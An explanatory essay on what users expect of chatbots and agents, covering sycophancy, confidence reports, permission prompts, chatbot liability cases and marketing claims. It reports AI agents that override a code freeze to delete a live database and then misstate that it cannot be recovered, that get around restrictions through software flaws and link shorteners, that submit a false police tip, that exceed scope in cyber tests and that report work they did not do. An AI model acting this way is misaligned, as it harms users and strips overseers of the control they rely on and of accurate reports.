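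Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which let them distinguish correcting an error from giving in to the user. Under most kinds of civil pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 70 to 91 percent of its replies, up from 15 percent without pushback, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when given an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. One of its replies announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new wrong number. A user who trusted that reply would have mistakenly believed that the model had checked its work and that the new answer was correct.

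A detailed explanation can also make an error harder to correct. On 21 of these problems, the researchers replaced Sonnet 4.6's first answer with their own text. Expressing doubt was less effective at getting the model to drop the wrong answer when the text was a full derivation with one mistake than when it gave only the wrong result. The model still corrected the flawed derivation in 38 to 57 percent of its replies, depending on how the doubt was worded. The experiment was small, but it suggests that asking for an explanation before asking "Are you sure?" may make the second question a weaker check.

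### When are self-reports informative?

A model's confidence can help a user decide what to check, as it did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Those experiments used probabilities that most users never see, but a user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Saadat and Nemzer asked for a number between 1 and 100, which they added to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong.

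Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13,795, which the researchers interpret as good calibration. But it gave 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, and would have scored 13,800 by always saying "100". The score therefore doesn't show that its numbers distinguished right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2 scored only 8,543, but it could have scored at most 6,600 by repeating a single number, so its numbers must have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. The same model gave up more than half of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?", so a user would have done better to ask it for a number.

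A model's report of low confidence is probably more useful than a report of high confidence, because models are so often overconfident. Trent Cash, who led the study of hand-drawn sketches, recommends asking chatbots how confident they are about important questions and distrusting an answer if the chatbot reports low confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) adds that models often monitor themselves better than chance, but this ability may be specific to the task. A model that judges its trivia answers accurately may not judge its legal research accurately.

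Developers can also train models to report their own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for getting a model to admit when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated** | 39.2% | 2.9% |
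| **Did not hallucinate** | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93 percent of its hallucinations, and about a fifth of its confessions were false alarms. These confessions would help a user decide which answers to check. However, a model can't confess to an error it has no way of recognizing. If a court overruled a case after the model's knowledge cutoff, the model could cite the case and report no problem.

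A check with tools can find such an error because it adds outside information. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* summarizes earlier research in which models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and often did worse after trying. A search of a case database can return no results no matter how confident the model is. A written recalculation like Sonnet 4.6's adds no outside information, but the user can check the steps for mistakes.

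A model's statement "I checked the database" does not prove that it did. The agents that claimed to have read every file had tools for reading them, but the log of their tool calls showed which files they had skipped. For the lawyer, a chatbot's assurance that a case is real is therefore much weaker evidence than a link to the court's opinion, which she can open and read.

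## What do users expect of an agent that acts for them?

A lawyer who doubts a citation can read the court's opinion before she files anything. But if she tells an agent to delete old drafts from a client's folder and it also deletes the signed contract, she can't catch the mistake until the contract is gone.

Her implicit contract with an agent therefore covers what it does along the way as well as the result. She probably expects it to

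- do only what she asked;
- keep within any limits she has set;
- ask before it does anything she could not undo;
- stop when something blocks it;
- remember what she told it earlier.

How much worse a wrong action is than a wrong answer depends largely on whether she can undo it. Let e be the chance of a mistake, c the chance that she catches it when she checks, H the harm if she doesn't, and R the cost of undoing it. On average,

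harm from an answer = e · (1 − c) · H

harm from an action = e · (c · R + (1 − c) · H)

Suppose that one result in 50 is wrong, the user catches nine mistakes in ten, an uncaught mistake costs her $10,000, and undoing one costs $200. Mistakes then cost her an average of $20 per answer, which she can check before using, and about $24 per action, which she can check only afterward. If she can't undo the action, every mistake costs the full $10,000, and the average rises to $200. Checking afterward then saves her nothing, so she depends on the agent to ask first.

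### The deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

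Lemkin seems to have expected the freeze to work like a lock, meaning software that refuses a command whatever the model writes. It was apparently only an instruction, which becomes part of the model's input and just makes some actions less likely. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with changes enforced by software, such as automatically separating test databases from live ones. He also announced a mode for planning with the agent without putting live code at risk.

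Lemkin was at least partly aware of the danger, though. Tom's Hardware notes that he had already complained of "rogue changes" and invented data, but still seemed positive about the product the day before he discovered the deletion. In a later post, quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he wrote that he had been excited to get back to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". So he already knew that the agent broke freezes, and may have been wrong only about how much damage the next violation could do.

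Lemkin made a second mistake after the deletion. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, and he apparently believed it at first. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Lemkin eventually tried a rollback and recovered the data. If he had kept trusting the agent, he would have lost the data permanently.

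When Lemkin questioned the agent, accusing it of deleting the database without permission during a freeze, it replied that it had "panicked". The reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the agent wrote it afterward, in answer to an accusation.

Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, deleted the files of a user who was only experimenting with it.

A year after the Replit incident, Anthropic found that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had counted on the test environment being offline, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected to the internet, the company said. The testers presumably assumed that anything the models could reach was part of the exercise.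 In a different test, with internet access deliberately switched on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither test shows how often an agent would do this in ordinary use.

Developers can also find such behavior before users do. In September 2026, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. The model did worse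 than its predecessor in tests of staying within its authorized scope and of reporting what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Users who had learned to trust the older model with a task would have had little reason to expect this of the newer one.

### Working around a restriction

Many people would expect an agent to stop and report back when it can't do a job as instructed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude carried on. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic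 says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In one case, Claude should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website, but it submitted them. Whoever set the task presumably saw filling in a form and submitting it as separate steps, and expected Claude to do only the first.

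Persistence also makes an agent more useful. If a document won't open in one program, the lawyer wants the agent to try another, but if a court's website requires payment, she doesn't want it to look for a way around that. Both are obstacles, though only the payment requirement is a limit that somebody set on purpose. She is unlikely to tell the agent which obstacles are deliberate, and it could easily mistake a limit in a page-fetching tool for a malfunction.

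In another case, Claude may have done what it was asked. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

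Taken literally, the instruction covered this. Anthropic had evidently assumed that an example task would not involve giving false information to the police, and almost any person would have understood that. The tip did no apparent harm because the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost 12 weeks later. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing and is changing how it trains its models.

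### Why do instructions leave gaps?

A lawyer who asks an agent to "delete the old drafts" hasn't said which drafts are old, or whether a draft the client has signed is still a draft. A human assistant fills such gaps with norms she shares with the lawyer. She knows that offices keep signed documents and that it is safer to keep a file too long than to delete it too soon. A model has learned from a lot of text that reflects these norms, so it will often fill the gaps the same way. But it may give a norm less weight than a person would when following the norm would keep it from finishing the task.

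Users can't prevent every unwanted action by writing longer instructions. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues argue in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that it may be impossible to define "harm" precisely or list every harmful action, partly because a model can find solutions that nobody thought to forbid. They imagine an agent that is asked to book a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to lower the fare. Few people would think to forbid this in advance. Some users might even be pleased, so a rule against it would not suit everyone.

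Bansal and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, draw on research into how people establish *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share. They list twelve challenges in communication between users and agents. Eight of them concern particular information that one side needs from the other:

| | What the user needs to know | What the agent needs to know |
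|---|---|---|
| **Before the task** | What the agent can do, and what it is about to do | The goal, and the user's preferences about how to reach it |
| **During the task** | What it is doing now | — |
| **After the task** | Whether it achieved the goal, and what else it changed | What to do differently next time |

The other four apply throughout: making the agent's behavior easy to verify, keeping it consistent, choosing how much detail to give, and deciding which past interactions matter. Bansal and colleagues based the list on earlier research and their own experience building agents. Most of their examples are invented, so they illustrate what can go wrong but not how often.

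In one of their real examples, a user asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset about leaves. The tool ChatGPT used to run code had no internet access, and ChatGPT plotted simulated data instead. The user might well have expected it to fetch the dataset, because it could browse the web, but would also have needed to know when it could browse.

People and agents may also use words differently. For the master's thesis *Fostering Appropriate Trust in Agentic Chatbots for Enterprise Use*, Adolfsson (2026) built a chatbot for a platform where companies rent out office space. Users asked questions in their own informal terms, but the chatbot needed exact names and filters to search the database. For example, a user who asks which kind of workspace is most "popular" might mean the one with the most bookings or the one that is most often full. If the chatbot picks the wrong meaning, its answer can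 be accurate and still mislead her.

Adolfsson also found that one failure on a basic task damaged users' early trust more than success on a complex task could build it. His study was small, but Dreyfuss and Raux would predict the result, since people treat failure at something easy as strong evidence of low ability. This would be a sensible way to judge a new employee, but it could lead people to give up on an agent that does harder work well.

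### What should an agent remember and report?

A person who tells an agent to "always show me the changes first" expects it to follow that instruction until she withdraws it. Whether the agent will do so depends on the product. In a long job, an early instruction could drop out of the model's limited input unless the software keeps it there.

An agent can also break an instruction that it still has. The Replit agent's reply to Lemkin quoted the order to show all changes, which suggests that the agent still had it. Repeating an instruction might help an agent that has lost it, but would help less when the agent still has it.

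People already both overestimate and underestimate how long chatbots remember things. Either mistake could affect what an agent does. A user who overestimates its memory won't repeat an earlier limit in the next session, and one who underestimates it may be surprised when an old preference shapes a new task.

An agent may need to treat preferences and permissions differently. Bansal and colleagues describe an email agent that keeps asking about tone, length and recipients after the user has made her preferences clear, and they argue that it should use what it has learned. This seems right for tone, but if the lawyer lets the agent email a client on Monday, she may not expect it to email that client again on Friday without asking. Bansal and colleagues also think users should always be able to limit which background information an agent uses, much as they can browse the web in private mode.

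In a study of an earlier generation of AI systems, cited by Bansal and colleagues, clinicians wanted to know before using a model what it was good at, where it struggled, and what its developers had designed it to do. An agent raises further questions, such as whether it can make permanent changes and whether the user can safely interrupt it.

After a task, users need to hear about side effects as well as the result. Bansal and colleagues suggest a summary of significant changes, especially irreversible ones. The summary would come too late to prevent a mistake but could still limit the damage. If the false murder tip had reached a detective, for example, a prompt warning could have saved the police from investigating it. But the summary helps only if it is accurate, and agents often report work they have not done.

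### When should an agent ask for permission?

Bansal and colleagues recommend that an agent get permission before taking an action that uses up resources, is irreversible, or might go against the user's preferences. They suggest that otherwise it should perhaps go ahead without asking. Sending an email uses almost no resources, but it can't reliably be undone. NDTV reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without human permission in tests that Anthropic described in February 2026.

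An approval prompt protects the user only if she reads it and can tell from it whether the action is right. The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues came close to testing this. Participants who saw the model's original messages accepted 78 percent of its wrong moves, almost the same share as of its correct ones. Their approval therefore did almost nothing to filter out mistakes, though more precise messages helped.

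These participants had nothing to do but judge the moves, so people in the middle of a working day may pay less attention. The share of prompts users approve doesn't show how often they accept one without reading it, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were harmless. A better test would be to insert a few plainly wrong requests and count how many of them users approve. Bansal and colleagues offer no such measurements, but they describe how inattention could arise. In one of their scenarios, an agent that manages a user's social media accounts sends so many notifications that the user overlooks one about a rescheduled post. The post then appears during a sensitive event and causes a backlash.

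Whether a prompt is worth the interruption depends on the action. Ignoring the chance that the user rejects a good action by mistake, it is worthwhile if

chance that the action is wrong × chance that she notices × harm avoided > cost of her time

Suppose the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and a prompt takes her 20 seconds to read, which costs about $1.70. The agent is about to delete a file that would cost $5,000 to recreate, and there is a 1 percent chance that it has picked the wrong file. If she notices 22 percent of mistakes, like the participants who saw the original messages, the prompt saves her $11 on average. A prompt about renaming a file, where a mistake costs $5 to fix, would save her about one cent.

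The chance that she notices a mistake also depends on how many prompts she gets. If many trivial requests lowered that chance from 22 to 5 percent, the prompt about deleting the file would save her only $2.50, barely more than it costs. The prompts about renaming files would then have wasted her time and made the deletion prompt less effective.

An agent can interrupt less by asking the user to approve a plan instead of every step. Bansal and colleagues mention a GitHub coding product that does this. But a plan can fail once work begins. In their example of an agent buying supplies for a business, an item turns out to be out of stock, or the cheapest store can't ship until the following month. The user approved only the original plan, so the agent would need to check with her when something important changes. Bansal and colleagues also suggest that an agent could estimate which steps would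 surprise the user and ask about those. This would have to work even for steps like opening a credit card, which the agent may not rate as surprising.

Asking too often defeats the purpose of having an agent. If the lawyer's agent took 200 actions to tidy the folder and asked about each one, she would spend 67 minutes reading prompts and might have finished sooner by doing the job herself. If it asked about ten deletions and nothing else, she would spend just over three minutes. Bansal and colleagues add that detailed instructions and constant review can keep an agent from trying another solution or recovering from a failure.

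## Who is responsible for an expectation that nobody wrote down?

If the lawyer's agent deletes a signed contract that she never told it to keep, it is not obvious who has let her down. The agent can't compensate her. Its developer may never have promised that it would keep signed documents, and she gave the instruction that led to the deletion. Philosophers disagree about whether she could have trusted the agent at all, but courts still have to decide who pays for the loss.

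### Can a machine make a commitment?

According to the philosopher Katherine Hawley, trusting someone to do something means relying on them to do it and believing that they have committed to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to rely on the leftovers, but he can't complain if there are none one day, because nobody had committed to feeding him. Similarly, people rely on a shelf but don't blame it if it collapses.

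Jonathan Tallant uses the term "contractual trust" for trust that someone will keep a commitment, and Jacovi and colleagues adopted the idea for AI. Philosophers disagree on the details. Tallant argues against Hawley's account in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), then suggests a way to repair it.

A language model seems closer to the shelf than to a colleague. It can produce the sentence "I'll remind you at 2 p.m.", but making a commitment means taking on an obligation that others can hold you to, and nobody can hold a model to an obligation. If this is right, the lawyer can rely on a chatbot but can't properly trust it.

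Under Hawley's definition, a person can trust a chatbot that has made no commitment, because the definition concerns what the trusting person believes. A lawyer who thinks a chatbot has committed itself to citing real cases, and relies on it to do so, meets both conditions even if she is wrong about the commitment. The objection then shows only that her trust rests on a mistake. The philosopher Kelsall proposes dropping reliance from the definition, but the same point applies, since Kelsall's account still requires a commitment.

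Another reply is that the commitment belongs to the company that makes the system, or to the *deployer*, the company that puts it in front of users. Jacovi and colleagues prefer the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer is obliged to carry out an agreement, even an expected or merely social one. This view fits a legal research tool whose maker advertises accurate citations, but it fits less well when the company has no idea what a user expects, as with the people who typed "clear" to make a chatbot forget. One person's expectation doesn't ordinarily oblige a stranger to meet it. The case for an obligation is stronger if the company encouraged the expectation, or knew it was common and did nothing.

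The third reply is based only on the user's attitude. Jacovi and colleagues define AI, for their purposes, as any automation to which the user attributes intent. So someone who treats a chatbot as if it meant to help her can trust it, whatever the machine is really like. This lets researchers measure the attitude without settling what a model is, but it doesn't establish who owes the user anything.

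The choice matters mainly for blame and makes little difference to whether a user's trust was misplaced. If a chatbot is like a shelf, a lawyer who receives an invented case has misjudged an object, and the remaining question is whether somebody built or labeled it badly. If the company made the commitment, it has broken its word, and she can reasonably resent that and ask for compensation.

Commitment also affects what counts as distrust. Hawley imagines an honorable person who campaigns to have her imprisoned. She can't rely on this person for help, but she need not distrust them, because they have no commitment to help her. Similarly, a user who knows that a model can't search the web can choose not to rely on it for today's news without distrusting anyone.

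### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and Moffatt asked its chatbot about them. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page on the same website which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

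Moffatt also phoned the airline. An employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying for it later. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight back (in Canadian dollars), applied for a partial refund, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page.

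The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this to mean that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

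Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care;
- what it told Moffatt was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it was negligent in saying so;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement;
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

The implicit contract is relevant to the fourth requirement. Moffatt had assumed that the chatbot described the airline's policy accurately. Rivers found this reasonable, because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. Air Canada had also failed to explain why customers should have to check one part against the other.

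He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (Two errors of addition in the decision seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

The decision is well known, but it is narrow and does not bind other courts. Air Canada also tried to rely on the terms of its tariff but never supplied them, so Rivers did not decide whether a clause in the small print could have protected the airline. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked either. Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released, so it may well have given scripted answers. A legal commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling as an incremental step beyond earlier law on preprogrammed tools.

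Reasonable care will probably be harder to define for a language model, since nobody can review all its answers in advance. An airline could still test its chatbot on common questions, or have it quote the policy page word for word.

### Why do courts expect more of lawyers?

Rivers did not expect Moffatt to open a link the chatbot supplied, yet judges have punished lawyers for not looking up the cases in their own briefs. The obvious reason for the difference is that lawyers have professional training and a duty to the court, while Moffatt was a customer asking a company about its own rules.

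In both cases, though, whoever passed the text on had to answer for it. Air Canada presented its chatbot's text to a customer as information from the airline, and a lawyer who signs a brief presents its contents to a judge as her own. Under this rule, a lawyer would have to answer for a brief she files, while an airline would have to answer for what its chatbot tells her about her flight.

Neither rule determines whether the lawyer or the airline could recover the loss from the company that made the model. That would depend partly on what the company had promised them.

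### Marketing claims and disclaimers

Someone who uses ChatGPT directly has no airline between her and OpenAI, so her expectations depend more on what OpenAI has told her. It has said quite different things in different places. The promotional examples in the table come from the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

| Subject | How OpenAI promoted it | What OpenAI warned elsewhere |
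|---|---|---|
| **Expert advice** | Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". | The terms of use, as of 2025, told users not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. |
| **Research** | A help page offered deep research with "cited, structured outputs". | Another help page warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. |
| **Running a business** | An advertising campaign showed ChatGPT diagnosing crop problems and keeping records for a 2,000-acre farm. | The terms of use told users to evaluate answers for accuracy. |

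These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a chatbot can be useful for farm records and still need checking. But advertisements reach people who never open the terms of use, and Florida's attorney general alleges that these advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Under American consumer protection law, whether an advertisement is misleading generally depends on the overall impression it gives, so a warning in another document doesn't necessarily make a misleading advertisement acceptable.

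Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than the complaint suggests. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the attorney general cites the broadcasters' finding that about 45 percent of AI answers about the news had a significant problem. That figure covers four assistants, and some of the problems were with the sourcing of answers that may have been accurate.

Regulators have an easier task when a company makes a specific, testable claim. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained any attorneys. In February 2025, the commission finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer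 unless it has evidence that it does.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states have the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The complaints are therefore not independent assessments of the evidence. Florida had already sued in June, and Texas has too, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

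The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that ChatGPT was safe. They also allege that it falsely presented the chatbot as "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, assistance with violence and suicide, and poor tax advice. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want courts to impose penalties and damages and to order changes to ChatGPT. Some of the demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that they are aligned with human values.

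According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, though "no system can be perfect", and that it was committed to working with states on industry-wide policies. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, adds that, by the company's figures, teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and mostly use it for learning, information or productivity. The vulnerable users in the complaints may be few but use the chatbot for hours, and an average reveals little about them. Having protections today also doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier statements about safety were accurate.

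The states will have to prove their allegations, some of which are more novel than others. Accusing a company of false statements is an ordinary consumer protection claim. The states also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks, and of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it. If courts accept these arguments, a company could be liable for an expectation it never stated, because it encouraged the expectation through the product's design or knew about the risks and didn't disclose them.

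California's suit against OpenAI (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, November 16, 2026) also concerns people who may never have used an OpenAI product. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had misled users and the public by assuring them that it monitored such models and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Knowing more about chatbots could not have protected Hugging Face, because it had no control over how OpenAI ran its tests.

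### Are conversations with a chatbot confidential?

Many users assume that what they tell a chatbot will stay between them and the company. Someone facing a lawsuit may also expect the chat to be protected like a conversation with a lawyer. That protection, called *attorney-client privilege* in American law, normally prevents the other side from obtaining what a client and a lawyer say in confidence about legal advice.

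Bradley Heppner, an executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a subpoena, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, though he typed in some information from them and later gave them the results. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents from his home. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them, and gave three reasons why the privilege did not apply:

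- Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff quotes a law professor's view that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", and adds that none could exist between a user and Claude.
- The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy said that it collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
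- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer. Rakoff considered this a closer question, but noted that Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

Another rule, the *work product doctrine*, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it did not apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

The second reason makes an unwritten expectation depend on a written policy, whether or not the user has read it. Rakoff does not say whether Heppner had. This reason is also the most debatable, because email providers can hand over data in legal disputes too, yet people don't generally lose the privilege by emailing their lawyers. The first reason doesn't have this problem, because those emails go to a lawyer.

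The evidence for the third reason was Claude's answer when prosecutors asked whether it could give legal advice. It answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This evidence is a little odd, because a model's description of itself does not reliably predict what it will do, and Claude had presumably given Heppner something close to legal advice. Still, Heppner might have realized from a warning like this that he was not talking to a lawyer.

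Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call it flawed and fear that it will limit access to legal help from AI. They think it would deny privilege even to a defendant who used an AI translator. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling's conclusion on privilege. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that Rakoff did not decide what happens when a lawyer uses AI herself or tells a client to use it, or when the tool is not open to the public.

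A federal court in Michigan had recently protected material that a party without a lawyer had prepared with ChatGPT. The two decisions may be compatible, because Rakoff counted the lack of a lawyer's direction against Heppner, and a person who represents himself is doing the lawyer's job. For the lawyer's clients, the safest course is to ask her before describing their cases to a chatbot. If she tells them to use one, the privilege might cover the conversation, though Rakoff said only that this was arguable.

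Users can also misunderstand what it means to share a document. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself in a trademark suit by Airbnb, gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder containing the company's confidential files. A court order allowed the use of AI on such files only after he had certified certain safeguards in writing. Tillman argued that he had never uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive, but he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report. On December 2, 2026, a judge in Kansas ruled that he had violated the order (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). An agent that runs on a company's model generally has to send a file's text to that company to read it, which is easy to miss because a folder on one's own computer feels private.

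A court can order the release of a conversation that a company wants to keep secret. Owen (2026), in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep the chat logs of an 18-year-old who killed eight people in British Columbia out of the public record. According to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), a federal judge in California ordered the logs released with most of the redactions removed, in lawsuits by victims, families and the province. The case is exceptional, but it shows that companies can't guarantee the secrecy some users rely on.

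### Are published behavior documents contracts?

A company could reduce the uncertainty by writing down how its models should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it reorganized on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes faithfulness as the foundation. Under this value, models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and an instruction is usually the clearest sign of what people value.

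This is close to the explicit contracts that Jacovi and colleagues recommend. It would also cover many expectations that users never state. If the lawyer asks an agent to delete old drafts, an agent faithful to her intent would keep the signed contract, because she obviously still wants it.

But the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and doesn't guarantee that they will. In Shen's terms, a contract needs a test that returns success or failure, and the value of honesty doesn't provide one, since it doesn't specify how many citations in a hundred may be false. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. That is probably right for the models, but broad values make it harder for a user to show that a particular answer broke the contract.

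It is also unclear who could enforce such a document. Florida's attorney general cites the Model Spec, but only to argue that OpenAI's nonprofit parent sets policy for ChatGPT and therefore belongs in the lawsuit. A state could in principle treat the Model Spec as a public statement and accuse OpenAI of not living up to it, much as California has done with the company's assurances about testing. If that happened often, companies would have a reason to publish vaguer documents.

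Few users are likely to have read the Model Spec. People rarely click even the sources in an AI search summary, and reading a long document about a model's values takes much more effort. The document can still help users indirectly if researchers and journalists compare it with what the models do. But it can't correct the expectations of a user who has never heard of it. That user could even be worse off in a dispute if a court treated the document as notice, as Judge Rakoff treated Anthropic's privacy policy.

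## What makes expectations more accurate?

The lawyer's expectations of her chatbot could become more accurate if she learned from its mistakes, took a course, read a notice, or used an interface that shows her more. The company could also change the chatbot to meet her expectations. Researchers have studied all five approaches, but few studies show whether people's trust became more accurate or just lower.

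### Learning from mistakes

Users can learn from experience what to expect of a system without the company having to spend anything, but they bear the consequences of the mistakes. Ryser and colleagues surveyed chatbot users about how hallucinations had affected their trust. About half (49 percent) said their trust had not changed, 20 percent said it had fallen slightly, and 31 percent said it had fallen a lot. In the same survey, 38 percent said they always verified answers, 51 percent did so selectively, and 11 percent never did.

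These answers probably overstate how much people check. In another survey that Ryser and colleagues cite, only 27 percent of people in Germany regularly verified AI-generated content. Some participants also said they always verified answers, but then admitted that they relied on a chatbot's summaries uncritically.

Someone who already expected occasional errors has little reason to trust a chatbot less after seeing one, so unchanged trust isn't necessarily a failure to learn. One survey participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning". But participants answered the survey only once, and it didn't measure how accurate their chatbots were, so its results can't be used to distinguish these people from those who ignored the evidence.

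Some participants learned to trust answers less when the stakes were higher. One said they trusted an answer "100%" if a mistake was acceptable, but "more like 70-80%" if it had to be correct. This is a sensible way to decide what to check, but an odd way to estimate accuracy. A chatbot doesn't become less reliable when an answer matters more, unless important questions also tend to be harder. Learning which kinds of answer fail, such as page numbers or recent rulings, would be more useful.

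For others, a single failure had a much broader effect. Some participants first learned that chatbots hallucinate from an example in the survey, and one of them wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who noticed one irrelevant link in an answer about mushrooms and then wanted to check all the websites. That reaction is reasonable, since one bad link is good evidence about a chatbot's other links. It would be weaker evidence about the chatbot's arithmetic, but Biswas and colleagues found that people carry beliefs from one task to another anyway.

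People also learn only from the errors they discover. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14 percent were not sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

### When an update undoes the lesson

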